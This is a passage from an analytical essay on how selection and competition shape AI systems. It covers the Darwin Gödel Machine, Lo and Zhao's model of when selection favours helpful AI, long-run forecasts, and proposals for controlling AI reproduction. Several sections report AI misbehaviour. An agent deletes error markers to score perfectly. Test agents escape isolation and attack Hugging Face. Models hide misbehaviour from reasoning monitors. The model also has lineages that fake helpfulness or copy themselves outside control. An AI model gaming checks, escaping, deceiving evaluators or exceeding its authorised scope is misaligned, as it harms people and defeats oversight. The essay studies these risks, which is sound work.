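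The system starts with an agent that uses a language model to read and write code. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, it repeatedly picks one agent from a population and has the language model make one change to improve that agent's coding. The system then tests the new version on programming problems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, over many rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

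This system easily meets Lewontin's conditions. The agents vary, new versions inherit most of their parents' code, and agents with better scores are more likely to have offspring. Müller and colleagues think the system is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, since better coding also makes an agent better at producing new agents. Boudry replies that it is a breeder scenario, because the researchers set the fitness criterion by choosing both benchmarks. He is right about that, since the agents ran in a closed environment and could reproduce only by passing the researchers' tests.

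But the Darwin Gödel Machine also shows how a breeder can get the wrong result. It produced the agent in Lo and Zhao's example, which got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect its errors. The researchers had set the criterion themselves to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it hadn't used, but for a while their best-scoring agent was one that had got around it. They noticed because they could read its code and compare it with its ancestors' code, which would be much harder with millions of agents or with changes to a model's weights.

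### Selection or only bad behaviour?

Market pressure on developers comes closest to meeting all of Lewontin's conditions outside the laboratory. Companies copy successful products and drop unsuccessful ones, so there is both heredity and selection. It is less clear which traits this selection favours. Boudry cites a post by Will Rinehart, who says that models have scored better on alignment tests over time and that the pressure to release new models has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. El and Zou's experiment suggests that training for sales or votes can make messages less honest. Both could be true if competition improves the traits that tests measure or customers notice, but not the others.

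Users' attachment to particular models is a smaller example. Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and the company then brought it back. This fits Hendrycks's prediction that an AI will last longer if people are reluctant to switch it off, and it required no planning by the model. The episode shows that a trait can help a model survive. To count as evolution by selection, later models would also have to inherit that trait because it had kept users loyal. A company could easily make that happen by training new models on conversations that users liked, but GPT-4o's return doesn't show that this occurred.

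In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay called this functional self-preservation and replication, and said it had erased the line between domesticated and feral AI.

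The incident shows dangerous behaviour that seems to have spread horizontally, from one agent to another through text. The figures show that agents influenced each other, but not that the agents that joined left more descendants than the rest. There may have been selection among the messages, if some wordings recruited more agents than others and the recruits passed those wordings on. Researchers could check this by tracing distinctive phrases through the messages. The behaviour could also enter a lineage of models if developers trained later models on records of the attack, or kept the versions that scored best because of the behaviour.

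AI systems are already under selection in Lewontin's broad sense, mostly by companies and customers. None of these cases shows a population of AI systems reproducing and evolving without people, which supports Boudry's view of the present. This is only partly reassuring, because people can select for harmful traits when they can't see the harm or when somebody else suffers it.

### Humans and AI as one individual

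These writers all treat humans and AI as separate parties, one of which might dominate the other. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, instead suggest that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them as a single unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) compares this to the origin of complex cells and lists people's growing dependence on AI among the early signs.

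Dependence alone doesn't allow selection to act on human–AI partnerships. Some partnerships must also leave more offspring partnerships than others, and the offspring must resemble them. Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests how this could happen. If parents copied the contents of their personal AI devices to their children's devices, an AI's information would pass down the family along with the family's genes. An AI that helped the family raise more children would then leave more copies of its own information. This passage from parent to child, called vertical transmission, tends to make replicators less harmful to their hosts.

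Today's AI mostly spreads differently. An AI's success depends very little on how many children its users have, because millions of unrelated people use the same model, the company can change it for all of them overnight, and any of them can switch to a competitor's. People can also still reproduce without AI, so their partnership with it doesn't meet West and colleagues' requirement that the parts of a new individual can no longer replicate alone.

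Even if such a transition happened, it might not be good for the humans in it. Mitochondria have survived inside other cells for well over a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can't leave. A human–AI individual could be very successful while the people inside it had no more independence than mitochondria have.

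## A formal model of when selection favours AI that helps people

An AI that couldn't do without people might evolve to look after them. The novelist Samuel Butler made roughly this guess in 1863, when he wrote that machines would probably treat us kindly because they would depend on us as much as we depend on "the lower animals". The comparison isn't very reassuring, since we eat many of the animals we depend on. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this idea mathematically. They assume that AI systems are under selection and ask when it would favour helping people. They find that dependence can be enough, but only while people direct their support to the systems that help them and those systems can't manage without it.

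### Spreading the risk of a shared failure

The model builds on an earlier one about animals choosing where to nest. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives an example in which three days in four are sunny. On sunny days, animals that nest in the valley have three offspring each and those on the plateau have none. On rainy days the reverse happens. An individual animal has the most offspring on average if it chooses the valley, but all the animals get the same weather.

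Brennan and Lo simulated several types, starting with ten animals of each. After 13 generations the type that always chose the valley had nearly 16 million members. Then it rained, and they all died. The type that chose the valley 75% of the time had only about 31,000 members at that point, but it reached 174 million by generation 25. If each animal had its own weather, always choosing the valley would have been best, because some valley nests would have survived in every generation.

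Copies of an AI model can also fail together, because they share weights, hardware and electricity supplies. Lo and Zhao model a lineage as many instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, an instance either helps people or is "self-directed", meaning it puts all its resources into making more instances. Helping uses a fraction *c* of those resources.

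With probability *p*, a shock hits the whole lineage, and its instances then need restoring. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they judge. If *H* is how much restoration people can provide, *A* is how much the lineage can provide for itself, and *m* is the normal number of successors, the average number of successors is:

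| | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | *m*(1 − *c*) | *sH* + *A* |
| Self-directed instance | *m* | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* |

### Why general goodwill isn't enough

Suppose helpful AI makes people richer, and they respond by doubling the resources of every lineage. If helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, a lineage that always helps still gets only 90% as many successors in a normal generation as one that never helps. The same is true if grateful people restore every system after a shock without checking whether it helped. Both lineages get the benefit, but only the helpful one uses resources to produce it, so selection favours never helping.

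If people judge better than chance, helpful instances have an advantage after a shock. Helping then works like insurance, with a small loss in most generations and a large gain in a few. For the case where people provide only restoration and no other reward, Lo and Zhao derive the share of its activity that a lineage should spend on helping to grow fastest in the long run:

favoured share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*

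Here *r* is 2*s* − 1, the difference between a helpful instance's chance of restoration and a self-directed one's. A negative result means the lineage should never help, and a result above 1 means it should always help.

Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and falls when helping uses more resources. Leakage is the restoration people mistakenly give to self-directed instances. Substitution is the restoration a lineage can provide for itself, which makes human help less valuable.

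The hedge term is easiest to derive when people judge perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself. If *f* is the share of the lineage that helps, only that share survives a shock, while a normal generation multiplies the lineage by *m*(1 − *cf*). Apart from constants, average log growth is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*), which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*.

The following figures are calculations from the formula for a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of helping of 0.1. They don't describe any real system:

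| Accuracy of people's judgements | Self-restoration, compared with human capacity | Favoured share of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 90% | None | About 8% |
| 90% | 3% | About 4% |
| 90% | About 6% or more | 0% |
| About 85.5% or less | None | 0% |
| 100% | About 20% or more | 0% |

So people could judge correctly 85 times out of 100 and selection would still favour AI that doesn't help. Shocks are so rare in this example that the insurance isn't worth much, and a self-directed lineage gets 15% of the available restoration without helping. If more reliable AI made shocks half as common, the minimum accuracy would rise to about 91.6%, so greater reliability weakens selection for helping.

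In practice, restoring a model may also reward traits that don't help people. For example, the users who demanded GPT-4o's return may have been attached to a model that wasn't good for them.

The advantage of helping can also be tiny. At 90% accuracy, a lineage that spends the favoured 8% on helping grows only about 0.2% faster per generation than one that never helps. If the helping lineage starts with 1% as many instances as the other, a bound proved by Lo and Zhao implies that it needs at least 2,275 generations on average to catch up. They assume a generation lasts between three months and a year, so catching up would take at least about 570 years on average.

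Developers who test variants to speed this up could select the wrong behaviour. A test lasting ten generations has about an 82% chance of containing no shock, and without a shock the lineage that never helps looks best. Testing more variants would then only lead developers to that behaviour sooner, as Lo and Zhao showed in their companion paper on the speed of adaptation.

### Paying for help

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, with money, data or hardware. Lo and Zhao measure this reward as a fraction *B* of an instance's normal successors. Selection favours helping all the time if *rB* is at least *c*. This is Hamilton's rule, except that *r* is accuracy of judgement instead of relatedness.

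Smaller rewards also have a large effect. In the same example, with 90% accuracy and no self-restoration, a reward of 5% raises the favoured share from 8% to about 21% under the full formula, and a reward of 10% raises it to about 89%. If the model is roughly right, regular rewards would encourage helpful AI much more effectively than the promise of rescue.

Much AI already earns its resources from customers, who in effect pay such a reward. But they pay for what they notice and want, which may not be good for them or for anyone else. El and Zou's sales pitches won some of their customers while becoming less truthful.

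### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can reduce its need for rescue by investing in backups. At 90% accuracy and a 10% cost of helping, each unit of resources spent on helping brings restoration worth 8*H* after a shock. Selection favours investing in backups only if the same unit spent on them brings more than that, and it then favours no helping at all. The switch is abrupt. Just after it, the lineage still spends about 0.8% of its resources on protection, as it did before, but people no longer benefit from that spending.

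Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed amount of computing power, and a lineage's own capacity starts at 1% of the human capacity available per instance. At 90% accuracy, the incentive disappears once there are about six times as many instances, because each can get less human help. This assumes that rescuing one instance leaves less for the others, which fits spare computers better than software repairs. One patch can fix every copy of a model, as Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in the preprint.

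People may also stop judging carefully, because checking what AI systems do takes effort and those who restore systems without checking still benefit if the systems become more helpful. In the original example, suppose some people always judge correctly and the rest restore at random. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection favours helping only if careful judges make up more than 71% of the population. If careful judges are right only 90% of the time, that threshold rises to about 89%.

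Lo and Zhao prove that careful judges die out if everyone shares the benefits equally. If judges keep enough of the benefit, careful judging can last, but only after enough people have taken it up. They model careful judging as an inherited trait that reduces a person's own reproduction, which is an odd way to model product testing. A society can tax everyone to pay inspectors, much as villagers pay forest guards. But taxpayers can also be tempted to let others pay, which can weaken inspection much faster than births and deaths would.

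### When some helping is too little

Selection can favour some helping and still leave people worse off. In the model, human population growth is

growth without AI + AI's influence × [*f* × benefit − (1 − *f*) × harm]

AI's influence rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If this influence can rise without limit, people eventually decline unless the benefit from helping outweighs the harm from self-directed activity. When 20% of activity is helpful, each unit of helping must do more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and when 8% is helpful, it must do about 12 times as much.

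In this model, AI can drive people to extinction only if it can also keep growing without them. If it can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population leaves it more exposed to shocks, so it shrinks too and people can recover. This supports part of Butler's guess, since AI's complete dependence on people protects them even when it produces little kindness.

With enough self-restoration, the outcome can depend on whether the human or AI population grows faster. A growing human population can provide more restoration, which makes helping more worthwhile, while a growing AI population makes any harm more serious. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point and the same 10% chance of a shock. In 52% of them, helping reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one pair of histories, people thrived in the one with five shocks in the first human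 generation but declined in the one with a single shock, because fewer shocks let the AI population grow faster.

### Penalties and pretending

People don't have to rely on rewards, since for now they can refuse to run systems they judge harmful. Lo and Zhao study this in a simpler version of the model, without shocks or rewards, where a penalty reduces the number of successors of any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. A lineage can respond by helping, or by spending resources either to look helpful or to copy itself outside human control.

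In their example, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, pretending uses 15% and escaping uses 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of helpful and self-directed instances, but never catch a pretender. The average number of successors, as a percentage of the normal number, is:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
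| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

Genuine helping does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. The weakest penalty is too small to make helping worthwhile. The strongest harms helpful instances so much when evaluators wrongly accuse them that pretending becomes safer.

The upper limit on the penalty comes from evaluators' mistakes. If they misjudged 5% of instances instead of 10%, helping would beat pretending even with the maximum penalty. But if pretending used fewer resources than helping, no penalty would work. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues that penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

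Helping established through penalties can also fade once the penalties stop, though perhaps slowly. In simulations where people went on favouring helpful systems after shocks, the average share of helping was still at least 87% during the first human generation after penalties ended, even though selection favoured shares of between 20% and 48% in the long run. Early good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that the new arrangement worked.

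### What the numbers depend on

The hedge requires instances in a lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one model may instead all behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either always helping or never helping. In the original example, people would have to judge with about 99.4% accuracy, instead of 85.5%, for selection to favour any helping, and it would then favour always helping. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither extreme. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that only some of the agents took part and that investigators also found refusals and restraint.

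The hedge is also weaker if only some failures are shared. If each instance in the example faced separate shocks, selection would favour helping only if human restoration gave an instance more than 4.9 times as many successors as a normal generation does, even with perfect judgement. A company that runs the same model in several data centres with separate power supplies may therefore have less need of this hedge.

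The results depend heavily on the length of a generation. Suppose the 2% chance of a shock applies to three months, but systems reinvest their resources only once a year. The chance of at least one shock per generation is then about 7.8%. If helping still uses 10% of a generation's resources, the favoured share at 90% accuracy rises from 8% to about 66%. Lo and Zhao acknowledge in a footnote that the limit *p*/*c* depends on how one defines a generation. AI companies update, copy and withdraw models on different schedules, so it is unclear which definition to use.

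The model treats people even more crudely, assuming that helpful AI makes the population grow and harmful AI makes it shrink, without specifying how. Birth rates have fallen in many rich countries, so AI that gave people longer, richer lives might also lead them to have fewer children. In the model, that would count as harm if the population shrank. The model also barely covers companies, which may restore a profitable system whether or not it helps the public.

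Nobody has the data to settle these questions. Lo and Zhao know of no record of shared failures that would let them estimate *p*, so they drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from ranges they chose for illustration. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough helping in 2.4% of them. Changing one range at a time raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing four together to 99.7%. With the original ranges, a 20% reward for helpful systems raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not probabilities of what will happen.

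## Long-run forecasts and proposals for protecting cooperation

Lo and Zhao's model covers a period in which AI may still need people. Other writers have tried to forecast what competition would do to human values over centuries or longer, once people can copy minds and settle other star systems. Nobody can test these forecasts yet. They are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to a bad outcome, and therefore which policies might prevent one.

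### What competition might remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that evolution's past progress is not a good reason to trust it to keep producing better things. Life on Earth went from single cells to people, but any species able to think about its past must have a past like that. If life had died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on steady progress.

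He then supposes that people can run copies of human minds, known as uploads, on computers. An upload could rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and hire other modules for language or for decisions about its life. Uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves would be less efficient, and competitors would gradually replace them. The economy might end up as a mass of modules trading with each other, cleverer than anything alive today, with nobody conscious left to enjoy the wealth. In a milder version, minds stay conscious but do only dull work, because friendship, art and play no longer help anyone compete.

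Bostrom doubts that showing off would preserve play and art, as it has preserved the peacock's tail. Uploads copy themselves and don't need to attract mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make showing off unnecessary. Many extravagant displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own property.

Most people today don't try to have as many descendants as they can; few men, for example, regularly donate to sperm banks. Bostrom thinks this restraint is temporary. If the number of uploads doubled every month and the economy doubled every year, which would be very fast growth, then after one year 4,096 times as many uploads would share an economy twice as large. Average income would have fallen by a factor of about 2,000.

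Bostrom concludes that we have no good reason to rule these scenarios out, but he doesn't claim that they will happen. They require a world in which nobody limits copying, and he accepts that mental modules may work well only when they fit together in something like a human mind.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) popularized a similar worry. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly income by $1. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. A farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. If they all follow him, they earn nothing. Alexander thinks competitors face the same trap wherever they can get ahead by giving up something they value, and that spare resources and coordination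 limit it only for now. The example shows how such a trap works, but not how often people get stuck in one, and some of the villages Ostrom studied did manage their fisheries.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the spread of farming as an example of an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. An evolutionary future could still turn out well, as farming arguably did for people born much later.

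Competition seems weaker now. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, though Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suggests that technology currently changes too quickly for selection to favour whatever works best at any one stage. If progress eventually slowed, selection would have time to do so.

### A race between the stars

Competition might be hardest to restrain in space, because it is hard to enforce a law on a ship travelling near the speed of light. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to other star systems. Each seed that survives builds a colony, which launches more seeds, and whoever reaches a system first keeps it.

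Suppose a colony launches a million seeds and ten survive to found new colonies. Some colonists could launch fewer seeds and use the resources they save to make each one faster. Even if only two survived, their descendants would multiply and reach the next systems first. Others could beat them by going faster still. At the front of the expansion, this continues until only one seed per colony survives on average. Anyone there who spends resources on comfort or art falls behind.

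Hanson derives this outcome from the assumptions that colonists differ, act independently, and race for long enough for selection to determine who leads. He doesn't assume that anybody wants it. *Space races* questions whether the race would last long enough, since ships that travel very long distances between stops go through few generations. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

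Hanson's essay *On Evolved Values* (2021) applies the same reasoning to motives. People have a jumble of desires that used to result in descendants. He predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will want more descendants and know that they do, because this goal can guide them in any environment. Selection also acts on altruism. If someone builds a useful bridge but leaves fewer descendants, or fewer people who share her ideas, bridge-builders like her become rarer. Hanson later added that maximising reproduction may sometimes serve other values too, but he thinks such situations would be hard to maintain.

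### Can good values copy the winning strategy?

An agent can pursue power without wanting it for its own sake. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, applied this point to space in 2012. Colonists who want to fill the universe with happy people could compete for territory as hard as everyone else and start making people happy only once there was nothing left to claim. The extra instructions their ships would have to carry might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would make them about four days late after ten billion light years at nearly the speed of light. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so this small disadvantage would never have time to build up.

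In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that selection favours patience rather than selfishness (quoted in Tomasik 2013, *The Future of Darwinism*). Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. If one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other spends 3%, the patient family will be nearly 50 times as rich after 200 years, whether it is saving to build hospitals for others or palaces for itself.

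Christiano later named a related idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that if an AI with bad values could use some plan to gain influence, people with similar resources and trustworthy AI could use a similar one. The assumption can fail when the two sides have different weaknesses. For example, an AI that needs only electricity could threaten to release a plague, but people couldn't make the same threat in return.

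Tomasik accepts that some altruism could survive in this way, but he doubts that patience would give altruists an advantage. Companies and armies also plan ahead, and an egoist who expects to live for a billion years has good reason to be patient. He expects concern for those who can't bargain, such as animals, to remain a minority value. He also warns that convincing theories are easy to construct for opposite conclusions, so he expects the balance between egoists and altruists to stay roughly as it is among powerful people today.

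There is a little evidence that patience helps. Vallinder cites a 2022 study by Sunde and colleagues, which found that patience is associated with higher incomes, more education and more capital. But having money can also make it easier to wait, and the study doesn't show that patient people are kind.

Good values might also spread because people like them. People move to countries that treat them well and copy institutions they admire. Assadi considers the possibility that many moral disagreements rest on factual ones and will shrink as people learn more. Both processes depend on people, or minds like ours, continuing to make the choices, so neither would have much effect on programs that spread by copying themselves.

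### Will values ever be free of competition?

These replies mostly assume that agents can keep their values while they compete. Bostrom thinks advanced replicators could almost eliminate random copying errors by checking each copy against the original. He is less confident about changes that come from learning or from combining parts of different minds. An AI that designs a more capable successor may also not know exactly what that successor will want. Agents that don't mind their values changing could skip the checks and expand sooner.

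If checking makes a lineage grow 1% less per generation than a careless rival, the rival will be about 150 times as large after 500 generations. If checking slows growth by one part in a trillion, as in the example of the colonists, it will make no practical difference. The dispute is therefore largely about how big the disadvantage is and how many generations pass before competition ends.

Those who expect values to escape competition point out that AI systems needn't age or die, and that operators can restore an earlier version if the systems' goals drift. Sceptics reply that nobody has found a separate part of a neural network that holds its goals and could be moved into a better network. Restoring an earlier version also discards whatever the newer one had learned. Nobody has measured how much effort it takes to verify a successor's goals, so both positions are guesses about technology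 that doesn't exist yet.

### Controlling how AI reproduces

The most direct proposal is to keep people in charge of which AI systems get copied, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent rents a server or starts another agent. This worked for the Darwin Gödel Machine in that its agents reproduced only inside Sakana AI's closed environment, but a small research project doesn't show that it would work for millions of agents with internet access.

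Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect clean-ups select for copies that are good at hiding. This makes early action much more valuable than late action. Suppose one copy in a million can evade detection. A population of 1,000 copies has only about a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a population of ten million almost certainly does. Frequent clean-ups also help. If each one removes 90% of the evasive copies, those copies will still die out as long as they multiply less than tenfold between clean-ups.

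Bostrom thinks it would be hopeless to rely on preventing every dangerous variant from arising. Some people would gladly make thousands of copies of themselves if they could, and a society that prevented all risky changes would have to ban most experiments in how to live.

Rana and Singh propose a way to detect when people are losing control of AI. Regulators would check whether an AI system can start new instances and pass on its prompts, memories or code. They would also check how these vary, what selects among the variants, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers would have to record which versions descended from which, and couldn't release systems that acquire computing power by themselves. Investigators could use the records to trace a harmful trait to its origin, much as Bennett, Li and Ma traced the errors in chain letters.

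The proposal is a short letter with no data, and it doesn't specify how much of each property is too much. An office assistant that remembers its users and can browse the web already has some of these properties. Developers could also build systems that stay just below any threshold, and records wouldn't cover someone who downloads an open model and modifies it at home.

Hendrycks suggests designing AI agents' goals carefully, constraining what the agents can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. The first two act directly on a system's behaviour, but only if its developer chooses to use them. If dishonest agents sell better than honest ones, companies will make fewer honest ones, so good design is unlikely to last in a competitive market unless institutions change companies' incentives. Institutions can do this by, for example, making companies pay for the harm their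 agents do, but they need some way to detect that harm.

### Changing the speed or the rewards

The epidemic models imply that slowing everything equally wouldn't change which replicator wins, so a useful rule would slow copying more than correction. For example, agents might have to wait a week before passing new instructions to other agents, while users could report and withdraw faulty instructions immediately.

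Platforms can slow copying. In April 2020 WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and it later reported a 70% fall in such messages. But WhatsApp can't read what its users send, so the figure doesn't show whether harmful messages declined more than harmless ones. Slowing copying can also delay useful changes, such as fixes for security flaws.

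Bostrom prefers changing economic incentives to imposing bans. In his upload economy, a government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise whole, conscious minds. Other kinds of mind, which might be very productive, could remain as long as they didn't take over all the resources that conscious minds need. Individuals wouldn't voluntarily give conscious minds enough support, even if they all wanted such minds to survive, because each person's contribution would make almost no difference. Lo and Zhao's targeted rewards for helpful AI also work by changing incentives.

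However, a country with such a policy may lose ground to one without it. If the two economies start out equal, and the first grows by 2% a year and the second by 3%, the second will be more than two and a half times as large after a century. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* warns that some countries may attract AI companies by removing safety rules, just as tax havens use low taxes to attract companies. Not every safety rule slows growth, since customers may prefer products they can trust, but rules that mainly protect people other than customers are likely to slow it.

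### A single authority or a binding agreement

Bostrom concludes that if competition would lead to a terrible outcome, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. It could be a democratic government, a dictatorship, an AI, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It would have no rivals, so it could protect things that don't increase production without being overtaken.

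Assadi adds two other ways to avoid an evolutionary future. Strong agreements between independent powers might be enough, or defence might become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. He argues that if an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of the three, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the others have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get this below 1%, they would have to give each nearly an 80% chance. The calculation leaves out human extinction, and its premise may be too strong, since competition could happen to favour things people want.

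Countries have sometimes cooperated without a world government, as when they agreed to limit the CFCs that damage the ozone layer. Agreements are much harder when one side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Assadi discusses a suggestion that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement automatically. But each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked sound but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it kept.

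A world government would have fewer problems with enforcement, but a tyrannical one might be almost impossible to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would have no freer countries to compare itself with and could stagnate without falling behind. Hanson worries that any civilisation that stopped evolving would slowly rot.

A strong enforcer also changes what selection favours. Hanson points out that if a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at winning its approval. Suppose a regulator decides which AI systems companies may copy. A company that spends 20% of its resources on lobbying has 80% left for making copies, but if lobbying doubles its chance of approval, it makes 1.6 times as many copies on average as an equally good competitor that doesn't lobby. Over time, the approved systems will increasingly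 come from companies that are good at lobbying, and those companies may then help write the rules.

Dividing authority can help. If a lobbyist has a 30% chance of winning over each of three independent bodies and needs all three, the chance of success is only 2.7%. But the bodies may not stay independent, and they will usually act more slowly than one would. Assadi suggests that agreements between states may be a more promising goal than a world government. That seems right as long as the dangers of competition are less certain than those of tyranny.

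### How much to lock in

Any arrangement that protects cooperation permanently must prevent later generations from changing it. Vallinder discusses how advanced AI could make this possible. In the past, values have changed when rulers died, rivals conquered a country or soldiers joined a revolution. AI systems that never died could go on enforcing one set of goals, and a government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't need the support of people who might rebel.

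Vallinder thinks we should be very careful about using that power, even for values that seem good today. Almost every earlier period held some values that we now find horrifying, and future generations may well think the same of ours. People also often don't know which parts of a working tradition matter. In 1860 European explorers ran out of food in Australia and learned to make bread from a plant called nardoo. They didn't know the full method that Aboriginal people used to make it safe, so they grew weaker on the bread, and some died. A society could make a similar mistake by locking in institutions it only partly understands.

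He favours the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal to lock in only what keeps other choices open. This would include free speech, fairly free migration and rules that stop any one country from dominating the rest. People could then try different ways of living and leave the bad ones.

This is more attractive than permanently fixing a complete moral code, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Variation and competition also give aggressive replicators a chance to spread. Someone also has to decide when a country has become dominant, and a rule that a majority can amend doesn't protect anyone if the majority changes its mind. A reasonable compromise would be to make it hardest to change the rules that prevent irreversible harm, such as extinction or permanent dictatorship, and leave most other questions open. Those rules would still need an enforcer, and that enforcer could be captured.

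### What AI developers have promised

Competition between AI companies already puts voluntary restraint under pressure. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the safety policy it adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

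The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to less careful rivals. Bostrom predicted in 2004 that powers that expect to lose a competition may give up values that put them at a disadvantage before anyone overtakes them. But if two companies are level and both follow the new condition, neither will pause, however worried they are.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in "We Must Pace the Frontier" for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion…* (September 2026). Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to verify, but letting them in is a much smaller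 sacrifice than delaying a profitable model.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had paused training its latest models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was real restraint, but it followed problems with OpenAI's own systems and wasn't part of an agreement with competitors.

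On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors could do some of the monitoring that lasting cooperation needs, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.
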